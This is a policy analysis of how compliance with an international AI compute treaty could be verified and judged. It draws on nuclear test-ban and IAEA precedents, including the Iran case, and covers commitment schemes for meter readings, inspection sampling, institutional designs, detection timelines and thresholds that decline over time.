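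### Proving a total without showing the parts

Zero-knowledge proofs are cryptographic methods for proving a statement without revealing the facts behind it. Suppose Anna wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours. Ben hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would have to guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so 20 correct answers should convince Ben, though he still doesn't know what the colours are.

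A related method would suit power readings. For each month's electricity use x, a sealed meter picks a random number r and publishes the signed code

C = g^x × h^r

where g and h are agreed public numbers, and the meter does the arithmetic in a way that makes it impractical to work backwards. Multiplying the codes adds the readings:

C₁ × C₂ = g^(x₁ + x₂) × h^(r₁ + r₂)

At the end of the year, the operator reveals the total electricity use and the sum of the random numbers. Inspectors multiply the twelve monthly codes and check that the result matches these totals. They learn the annual figure but not how it varied from month to month. The operator could instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show only that the total was below a limit.

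This method also addresses Daley's worry about future computers. Any reading could have produced the same code if paired with the right random number, so even unlimited computing power couldn't recover the reading from the code alone. An operator with a future quantum computer might be able to match the codes to a false total, so inspectors should check the totals promptly.

The mathematics is well understood, but it applies only to the numbers the meter signed. If somebody ran a cable around the meter, the proof would still be valid. Proving that a cluster performed an entire training run as declared would be much harder, because current methods need far more computing to prove a calculation than to perform it. Daley adds that a proof can't settle how much remaining risk a government should accept.

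### Summaries first, details on request

The seismologists' division between short reports and full recordings continues in the auxiliary stations, which send their data only when the IDC requests it. An AI cluster could likewise send a daily summary and keep the full record on site, with hourly codes to prevent later changes, as in Harack and colleagues' scheme for network traffic. Inspectors could then ask to see a few hours of the full record.

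Inspectors would need only a few hours of records to find a large hidden run. A run of 116 days takes up about 32% of the hours in a year. If inspectors chose ten hours at random, they would have a 98% chance of picking at least one during the run, and would see only 0.1% of the year's record. This assumes that the full record for an hour would expose the run, which is still uncertain for network traffic and chip activity.

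Seismologists know which recordings to request because other stations have detected the same event. An AI inspectorate would seldom have such a clue. If it requested data from a particular night because of an intelligence tip, it might expose the source. It could instead request data from random times and hide any suspicious night among them.

Delaying the release of data also protects secrets, because a competitor learns less about this year's methods from last year's power readings. But with a six-month delay, the 116-day run would end before any of its readings were released. Daley points out that if a violation is found after the developer has trained and copied the model, others learn of it but get no warning. Delay therefore suits the details of lawful work better than the signs of a violation. A meter could send an alarm at once and keep its ordinary readings sealed for a year.

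### Who should see which data

These methods would allow an AI agreement to divide its data roughly as follows.

| Data | Who should receive it | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images and trade totals | All members | Several countries already hold them |
| Declared clusters, rounded chip totals and completed large runs | All members | Members need them to compare declarations with outside evidence |
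| Codes for sealed records, and a list of silent instruments | All members | They expose changes and gaps without revealing the readings |
| Serial numbers, exact chip counts and repair logs | Inspectorate | They could reveal weak points and how reliable the chips are |
| Detailed power readings and selected hours of activity | Inspectorate, on site where possible | They could reveal a company's research methods |
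| Models, training data, programs and customers' requests | Nobody outside the company; a sealed facility may process them | Someone could copy them |

Besides searching satellite images, a national institute in Kenya or Norway, for example, could use the open data to check that the yearly totals matched the codes. But it couldn't find 4,000 missing chips in a national total rounded to the nearest 50,000, so the inspectorate would need the exact figure.

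A state should give the inspectorate only what it could tolerate being leaked. The inspectorate's staff would come from many countries, and rival intelligence services would try to recruit them. So even at a trusted international body, no person should have access to the most valuable material, above all the models.

Military clusters will be the hardest to include in this scheme. A government might let inspectors count the chips and receive a yearly total of electricity use, but refuse to let them see even one hour of the record. The yearly total would show whether the cluster could have completed a 10^27 run, but not whether it did.

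## Who judges the evidence, and how quickly

If a power meter records a pattern typical of training at a site that has declared only inference, inspectors have to find out why. Somebody then has to decide whether the explanation is good enough and what to do if it isn't. National institutes could collect and analyse such readings, but they aren't necessarily the right bodies to make those decisions. States have divided these jobs differently for nuclear tests and for nuclear material.

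### Events without verdicts

The International Data Centre (IDC) reports the place and time of an event, and it can screen out events that look clearly natural. It never announces that a state has tested a bomb, and member states make the final judgement on any event. In the treaty text that Justice Canada publishes, the data centre is part of the technical secretariat, separate from the Executive Council, where 51 member states would handle disputes.

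A government that suspects a test can ask the other government for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours. Once the treaty is in force, it could also request an on-site inspection. The council would have 96 hours to decide, and the inspectors would have to arrive within six days of the request.

Under the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), an inspection needs 30 of the council's 51 votes. This was a compromise reached in the last weeks of the negotiations, when China wanted a two-thirds majority and several Western states wanted a lower threshold. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, so 22 members can stop an inspection by abstaining. If a request is frivolous or abusive, the council can make the requesting state pay for the preparations and can suspend its right to request another inspection.

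States that distrust each other can all keep using the data centre because it never accuses anyone. When the United States accused China of a secret test in 2020, the CTBTO could report two tiny events without taking a side. But nobody could settle the argument, and a government without good seismologists had to choose whose analysis to believe.

AI institutes could easily report what they find and leave governments to decide whether it is a violation. For example, an institute would report that a building has enough cooling for 50,000 chips and is missing from the declaration.

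### When the inspectors draw the conclusion

In nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's secretariat collects the evidence and draws conclusions from it. Every year it states whether each country's declared material has stayed in peaceful use. If it finds a serious problem, it reports to the 35-state Board of Governors. The Board can find a country in non-compliance and refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

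Having the secretariat judge the evidence suits confidential evidence, because most governments never see the inspectors' measurements and couldn't judge them. It also gives members one answer instead of dozens. But once the secretariat reports that a state may have broken the agreement, that state has a reason to attack the secretariat's neutrality.

The procedure can also be slow. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December.

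Ansari points out that the IAEA depends on its members' consent and can't enforce anything by itself, and that an AI agency would face the same limit. The limit would be tighter for AI because the United States and China, the countries with the most chips, can both veto Security Council resolutions, so a referral would not lead to sanctions against either.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a way around the veto. If a participant reported a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could only help restore them. Britain, France and Germany used this clause in August 2025, and the sanctions came back in September, although Russia and China dispute that they are valid. An AI agreement could work the same way, for example by suspending chip sales to an accused country unless the other parties voted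 to continue them.

### Iran after June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Nineteen members voted for the resolution, eleven abstained, and Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. The next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities, and the United States joined on 22 June. Israel must have planned the campaign long before the vote, so the Board's finding probably didn't cause it. But Iran could easily connect the two.

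The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a report to the Board, describes the months that followed. The agency withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September. By November, inspectors had returned to the Bushehr power plant and four undamaged facilities in Tehran, but to none of the seven bombed facilities that had held nuclear material.

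A year later, IAEA inspectors still had no access to Iran's bombed sites, and during the latest quarter they inspected only Bushehr (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). At a Security Council meeting in October, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had asked for immediate access (Al-Monitor, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*).

Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. This contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to check such material every month, and it has now missed about seventeen checks. The agency also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on the day of the Board's vote. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the bombing began.

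Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran says it can't discuss inspections while the American president threatens its nuclear sites. Iran also objects to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and says it will resume full safeguards when conditions permit. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no technical obstacle keeps the inspectors out. Iran has good reason to fear another attack, since the United States and Israel struck it again in February 2026, but a state hiding uranium could give the same reason for refusing inspections.

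The IAEA's procedure produced a finding, but the agency then lost the access it needed for the next one. An AI agreement backed by force could run into the same problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty of November 2025, would permit military action against AI hardware as a last resort, and cites the strikes of June 2025 as a precedent. The threat might deter cheating, but it would also make the list of declared clusters a list of targets, and a government that feared an attack might shut out inspectors when other governments most needed them.

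Daley suggests a scale of milder consequences, such as closer inspection or the loss of market access. These should apply if inspectors lose access, even without proof of a violation, because a forbidden training run could finish while the other parties waited for proof.

### Three inspections or seven

No monitoring system catches everything, so whoever judges the evidence needs a standard for how much doubt is acceptable. In 1963, the Soviet Union and the United States disagreed about that standard for underground nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, while the United States demanded seven, down from about twenty.

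Suppose that seismometers left 50 tremors a year unexplained and that inspectors chose among them at random. The chance of visiting the site of at least one secret test would have been:

| Secret tests in the year | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6% | 14% |
| 5 | 28% | 55% |

Inspectors would have done better than this by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Still, the judgment that 28% was too low and 55% was enough was political, and no seismologist could have proved it. Daley notes that the two sides still disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so compromising on five might not have saved the talks.

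A longer dispute concerned tests muffled by a large underground cavity. American physicists predicted the effect in 1959, and in 1966 the United States tested it with a 380-ton nuclear explosion in a Mississippi salt dome. The signal was about 70 times weaker than a bomb packed tightly in the ground would have produced, which lowers the magnitude by about 1.8. By the hard-rock formula, a muffled one-kiloton test would register at about magnitude 2.6 instead of 4.45.

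A state that wanted to muffle a one-kiloton nuclear test would need a cavity roughly 50 metres across, deep underground. It would have to dispose of about 65,000 cubic metres of rock or salt without attracting attention, and keep the radioactive gas from escaping. Daley, who draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes how opponents of a test ban could assume the easiest conditions for cheating and call any remaining chance of it unacceptable. Supporters could stress the practical difficulties and the consequences of getting caught. Both sides could cite sound physics, but physics couldn't settle how much risk to accept.

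The parties to the reference agreement would likely have the same dispute over training runs split between many small sites, so they should write down a detection standard before anyone makes an accusation. They might require a 90% chance of detecting an undeclared 10^27 FLOP training run before it is half finished. The IAEA's significant quantities and detection times set similar standards for uranium and plutonium. AI institutes could calculate how many inspections each standard would require, but governments would have to choose one.

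### What past treaties did

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, looks for patterns in a database at Uppsala University of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time and inspectors from an institution 4.9% of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time.

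The difference is partly due to the number of states involved. Two states can easily arrange to inspect each other, but a hundred states would form 4,950 pairs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. They see strong historical precedent for institutional inspectors in a multilateral AI treaty.

The precedent seems weaker than that, since slightly more than half of the multilateral cases did not use such inspectors. The percentages also don't show which kind of inspector caught more cheating. An AI treaty with a hundred members might work more like a bilateral one, because the United States and China have most of the chips.

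The database also contains ten clauses that forbid states to interfere with each other's satellites and other intelligence tools, all of them in bilateral treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore think that protecting such tools in a multilateral AI treaty would be new, but the multilateral test-ban treaty already protects them, as the commentary on the draft treaty of November 2025 points out. The drafters of an AI agreement could start from the test-ban treaty's wording.

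### Four ways to organise the judging

The Uppsala plan, which came from a two-day workshop in April 2026, would create a new organisation modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A global network would continuously collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with readings that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites when something looked wrong or a state requested a visit.

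The plan's most unusual feature is an automatic trigger, which would start an inspection when an anomaly is large enough, without an accusation from any state. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states don't use their right to demand inspections when the suspect has a powerful protector. The record of the chemical weapons treaty supports this argument. The treaty lets a requested inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes within 12 hours to stop it, yet no member has requested one since the treaty took effect in 1997.

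False alarms would be the trigger's main problem. At the rate in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation of power meters, a country with 200 declared clusters would have about 110 false alarms a year. If each one started an inspection, the country would soon want to leave the agreement. A trigger would be more acceptable if it required two independent signs, such as a power alarm and a group of chips missing from their listed location. The Uppsala plan leaves the trigger's calibration for later.

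Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would harmonise national rules and monitor whether governments apply them to their own developers. The agency could grow out of the network of AI institutes, beginning with joint evaluations and later trying out data-centre inspections. A second agreement would bar countries from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regulatory systems. This could put strong pressure on countries that depend on imports, but less on China, which makes some of its own chips, and hardly any on the United States, whose companies design most of the others.

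Under the draft treaty of November 2025, a central technical body would keep the chip registers, receive reports of medium-sized training runs, and be able to order a pause. But it would answer to an Executive Council that at first would have only two members, the United States and China, each able to veto the technical body's decisions. Once the council approved a challenge inspection, the suspected country would have 24 hours to open the site.

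The council would have to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. To deal with this, the drafters rely partly on both countries running their own verification efforts, with the technical body required to give them everything it learned. The drafters think the two would insist on doing their own analysis anyway. They also think a small council can revise the agreement faster than a large one. Other members could join the discussion if invited but would have no vote.

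American and Chinese inspectors could also check each other without a central body. Under the INF missile treaty, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each government could rely on what its own inspectors saw. But when the United States accused Russia in 2014 of building a forbidden missile, Russia denied it and no third party could settle the dispute. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

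Daley's version adds a technical secretariat that both governments would control. It would receive narrowly defined records, compare them with chip inventories, and request access if they didn't match. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and how to respond to one. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) would start with only a dialogue in which each side learns how well the other understands the risks. The dialogue needs no judge because neither side has promised anything the other could enforce.

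| Design | Who collects the evidence | Who judges it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uppsala plan | A new organisation | Triggers start inspections; the plan doesn't say who gives the verdict | False alarms |
| Belfield's agency | National regulators, with the agency checking them | The agency certifies each country's system | Little leverage over the two leading powers |
| Draft treaty of November 2025 | A technical body, plus American and Chinese agencies | A council of the United States and China | Either can block an inspection of itself |
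| Daley's US–China agreement | Companies and a joint secretariat | The two governments, by rules set in advance | Nobody can settle a deadlock |

Koopmanschap and Barten leave two questions to later work: how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what should happen when someone detects a violation. Neither question has a technical answer, and the designs differ most on these points.

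The draft treaty's consensus rule seems the worst choice for inspections, because the two states that others most need to inspect could block them. The chemical weapons treaty has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects. Washington and Beijing might both refuse it, though each would gain the same right to have the other inspected. Outside observers could help with deadlocks, as the IAEA does by drawing its own conclusions about Argentina and Brazil alongside their joint agency. For AI, a panel of American, Chinese and third-country scientists could publish how likely it thinks each explanation of the evidence is, including any disagreement among its members. Governments would still decide, but they would find it harder to misrepresent how strong the evidence was.

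### A hundred and sixteen days

Test-ban inspectors have to work quickly because aftershocks die away and xenon decays, but the explosion itself is over before anyone can respond. With an AI training run, acting quickly might also stop the violation, but only while the run is still under way.

The kinds of evidence differ greatly in speed. Some of these figures are rough, since nobody has yet run such a system.

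| Evidence | How soon it could arrive |
| --- | --- |
| Current sensor on a declared chip | Seconds |
| Power meter at a declared site | Usually within a day |
| Load reports from the electricity grid | A day to a month |
| Satellite images of a new building | Days to weeks, often before the chips arrive |
| Customs and sales records | A month or more |
| Updated chip register | Up to 90 days under the draft treaty |
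| Re-running part of a declared training run | About a month with 1,000 chips |

Suppose a declared cluster starts a forbidden run and its power meter triggers an alarm after one day. The draft treaty gives the accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain. If the council then takes a week to approve an inspection and the site opens a day later, the inspectors arrive on day 14. By then the run is about 12% complete, early enough to stop it.

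Now suppose the state moves 100,000 of its 445,000 registered chips to a secret building just after updating its register. The next update is due 90 days later and may be false. Even if it shows that the chips are missing, the questions and votes would take the same thirteen days and end on day 103, when the other parties still wouldn't know where the chips are.

Random checks would find missing chips much sooner if inspectors spread them over the year. If more than a fifth of the chips were gone, twelve checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. At 330 checks a year, inspectors would complete twelve in about two weeks. If they did all 330 during one annual visit, the run could begin and end between visits.

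Chips that never entered the register would be harder to find. Satellites have an advantage here because analysts can see the building before the run begins. Even a fast builder needs several months, so an institute that searched new images every month would have several chances to notice the site.

Larger clusters leave less time. A million chips at 10^15 operations a second would complete the run in under twelve days, two days before the inspectors in the first example arrived. Such a cluster would be very hard to hide because it would draw about 2 GW, but the operator of a declared one could break the rules before a council could vote. Inspectors would need a standing right to enter sites of that size.

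### Thresholds that grow old

Better training methods also reduce the compute that a given ability requires. The draft treaty uses a 2024 estimate that this amount falls by a factor of three each year. Chips also perform about 1.6 times as many operations per watt each year, according to the estimate by Scher and Thiergart. If both trends continued, a developer could match the ability of today's 10^27 run with much less:

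| Years from now | Operations needed | Power for a 116-day run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^27 | 200 MW |
| 1 | 3.3×10^26 | 42 MW |
| 2 | 1.1×10^26 | 9 MW |
| 3 | 3.7×10^25 | 2 MW |

After two years the site would draw less than 10 MW, the size at which analysts can fairly reliably recognise a data centre from space. The true rates could be slower or faster, and progress is uneven. The draft treaty cites an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Daley adds that a model can also gain abilities by using more compute on each answer, which involves no new training run to declare.

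Whether the threshold should move down or up depends on its purpose. The draft treaty is meant to keep dangerous abilities out of reach, so its threshold would have to fall as methods improve. Belfield describes thresholds that rise over time so that they still cover only a few frontier systems. If frontier training compute kept doubling every six months, a threshold that followed it would rise sixteenfold in two years. Over the same period, the compute needed to match today's frontier would fall ninefold, leaving the threshold 144 times higher than that amount. The reference agreement's parties would have to decide whether to monitor the leading developers or track a particular level of danger.

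The draft treaty would let the head of the technical body lower thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto approval. A developer in one of those countries might then only have to pause its 116-day run for a month. Either country could also veto other changes. The parties would review the whole agreement every three years, by which time the 200 MW in the table would have fallen to 2 MW.

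A fixed schedule might work better. The parties could agree at the start that the threshold halves every year unless the council votes to stop it. A veto would then preserve the stricter rule, as in the Iran deal. There would be more runs to declare each year, many of them harmless, and the schedule could easily be wrong. But the council could correct an overly strict schedule more easily than it could agree on a new limit from scratch.

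### Finding and paying the inspectors

Inspection methods would also need constant revision. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that chemical weapons inspectors' procedures from 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. They estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits staff to seven years of service, so it loses experienced people.

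A hundred specialists at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, more than a third of the CTBTO's budget. That is less than 2% of the price of the chips in one 100,000-chip cluster, so the leading AI countries could afford it. They might find it harder to explain to other international organisations why an AI inspector earns four or five times as much as a nuclear inspector.

Most of the verification work doesn't require expensive specialists. Technicians can count chips, check seals and calibrate meters. Specialists would be needed mainly to decide whether an unfamiliar workload was a forbidden training run or something unusual but permitted. National institutes could lend them for a year or two at a time, which would keep their knowledge current. Some would have divided loyalties because they would expect to return to their own government. An American and a Chinese specialist should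 therefore examine each serious case together with someone from a third country.

The draft treaty would let both the inspected state and the state requesting the inspection approve the inspectors. This could leave very few approved inspectors, particularly if each side rejected the other's best candidates. Limiting the number of rejections would help.

Having too few specialists would also delay the resolution of alarms. If each of the 110 false alarms in the earlier example took two people three days to resolve, 200 clusters would keep three specialists busy all year, and 2,000 clusters would need thirty. With only ten, most alarms would have to wait. If a real alarm waited two months, the parties would have less than half of the 116 days left to act.
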